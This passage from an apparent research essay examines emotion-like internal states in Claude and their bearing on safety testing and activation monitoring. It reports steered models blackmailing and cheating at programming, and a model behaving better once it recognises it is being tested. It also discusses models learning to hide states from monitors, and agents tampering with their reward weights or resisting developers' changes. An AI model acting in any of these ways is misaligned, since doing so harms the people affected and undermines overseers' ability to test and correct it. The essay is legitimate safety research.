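This objection is right about persistence but overstated about attention. Goldenberg and Gross point out that the structure of the computation is the same on every pass through the network. But how much attention a model gives each earlier word depends on its activations, so a vector added in one layer can redirect attention in the next. Researchers could measure whether the "desperate" vector narrows attention to the threat. They could also count how many words a steered model writes before it acts, as a rough equivalent of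 decision speed.

### State signals and broadcast content

Global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, describes a different kind of global signal. It holds that a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The signal carries content, such as the word a person is trying to remember, to every part of the system.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something similar in Claude. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in its activations that makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word now or later. They call the contents of these directions the J-space. About 25 directions are active at a time, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

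Replacing one direction with another shows that many processes use the same content. Replacing "France" with "China" inside the model made it answer questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 such swaps, and in 101 at double strength, so the method is far from complete. Other processing doesn't depend on the J-space. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French", the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but went on writing in Spanish.

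The same method suggests a test for telling content from state. Swapping France for China changes each answer to a fact specific to China, whereas a state should push behaviour in a consistent direction across unrelated tasks. Desperation passes this test because it raised the rates of both blackmail and cheating at programming. But the "desperate" vector is best described as content with some of the effects of a state, because it also makes words like "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely and responds to desperate characters in stories.

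One of Gurnee and colleagues' examples shows how content can act like a learning parameter. They told the model that its last choice between A and B had made it either happy or sad, then asked it to choose again. The model repeated the choice when told it had made it happy and switched when told it had made it sad. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space before it chose, and swapping them reversed the choice. Fitting a learning model to such choices would give a high learning rate even though no weights had changed, as with Wang and colleagues' frozen network.

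Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, see close parallels between the J-space and the human workspace in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). But they note that Claude has nothing like the chemical and brainstem mechanisms that keep an animal awake and alert. Those mechanisms help determine whether the brain's workspace operates at all, and sleep or coma can shut it down. Removing the J-space's main contents left Claude able to classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, though its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell to near zero. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that this resembles a loss of consciousness. Claude therefore seems to have a good candidate for broadcast content but, so far, no equally good candidate for a global state signal.

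### Does a test in one state predict behaviour in another?

If an internal state can change how an agent behaves, a safety test could give the wrong answer because the agent was in a different state when the test took place. The argument has two premises:

1. The same model, with the same instructions, misbehaves at very different rates in different internal states. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering results support this.
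2. Models are often in a different state during tests than in use. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during safety tests, and removing them sometimes brought out bad behaviour that the model had otherwise not shown.

Testers who see the model only in its calm state might record no blackmail. If one in ten real cases puts the model into the desperate state, the true rate would still be 7.2%. Sofroniew and colleagues faced a similar problem. They had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognised the blackmail scenario as a test so readily that it never committed blackmail in it.

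Goldenberg and Gross's position suggests the objection that if an emotion vector is just another effect of the context, then test conversations that cover the contexts of real use will also cover the states, and testers need no special theory of drives. This is correct in principle, but some contexts take a lot of computation to reach. In one long programming session, the "desperate" vector became active when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens (word pieces) of its allowance and still had work to do. Steering lets testers find out what a model might do in such a state without first processing half a million tokens. A related worry is that steering may force the model into states that no real conversation produces. Some reassurance comes from six versions of the blackmail prompt run without steering, where the versions that activated "desperate" more strongly also tended to produce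 more blackmail.

### Monitoring and limiting a narrow channel

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using their vectors as monitors. If the desperation or anger vector became very active while a model was working, the system could check its output more closely, call in a person or calm the model. Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience group, compares this approach to psychiatric monitoring and intervention. The case for it is that a few numbers influence many kinds of behaviour, and developers can read them even when the text shows no sign of emotion, as in the transcript of methodical cheating. Developers could also limit these few numbers, whereas limiting millions of separate activations would be impractical.

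It is less clear how few numbers a monitor would need to track. The two main dimensions of the emotion vectors, which roughly correspond to pleasantness and intensity, account for 26% and 15% of the variation among them, so a monitor that tracked only those two would miss more than half of it. It could also raise false alarms, because the vectors also respond when a model processes text about someone else's despair.

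Limiting these signals also has side effects. Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more likely to flatter users and go along with their delusions, while steering away from them made it harsher. Reducing nervousness made the model blackmail more often, apparently because it had fewer moral reservations. No single setting of a vector was best for everything, just as no single learning rate suits every environment.

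Sofroniew and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection. If developers train a model not to show negative emotions, it may learn to hide the corresponding states rather than stop having them, and it could then learn to conceal other things too. A monitor is therefore safest when developers use it only to observe, because a low reading is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong once they have trained the model to keep it low.

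### Agents that can reach their own modulators

An agent might learn to control a signal that affects its score. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that a reward-maximising agent that could alter its own inputs would choose to feed itself high rewards instead of earning them.

Drives add more global signals that an agent could manipulate. Suppose an agent built on Reward Bases expects 2 units of food and 5 of water, both with a weight of 1, for a total value of 7. If it could raise the weight for water to 10, it would increase the total to 52 without getting any more water. Xu and colleagues fixed the reference discount factor in their self-tuning agent to prevent a similar problem.

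Whether an agent would do this depends on which weights it uses to judge the plan. If it uses its current weights, it gains nothing by raising the weight for water, since it would still end up with 2 units of food and 5 of water. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues recommend designs in which the agent judges future outcomes by its present reward function. Some agents of this kind, however, have a reason to stop their developers from changing the weights later. An agent's influence over its own modulators is also not always harmful. Silvetti and colleagues' model of the cingulate cortex, for example, controls its own neuromodulators to earn more real reward.

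The relevant evidence on language models concerns what they can do, not what they are inclined to do. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-space although the output never mentioned fruit. Claude's control was imperfect, since telling it to ignore a topic left more of that topic in the J-space than giving no instruction, as happens to people who try not to think of a white bear. These experiments show that a model can change its broadcast content on request. The same kind of instruction did not change its representation of the text outside the J-space, and nobody has yet shown a model adjusting a state such as desperation to do better at a task.
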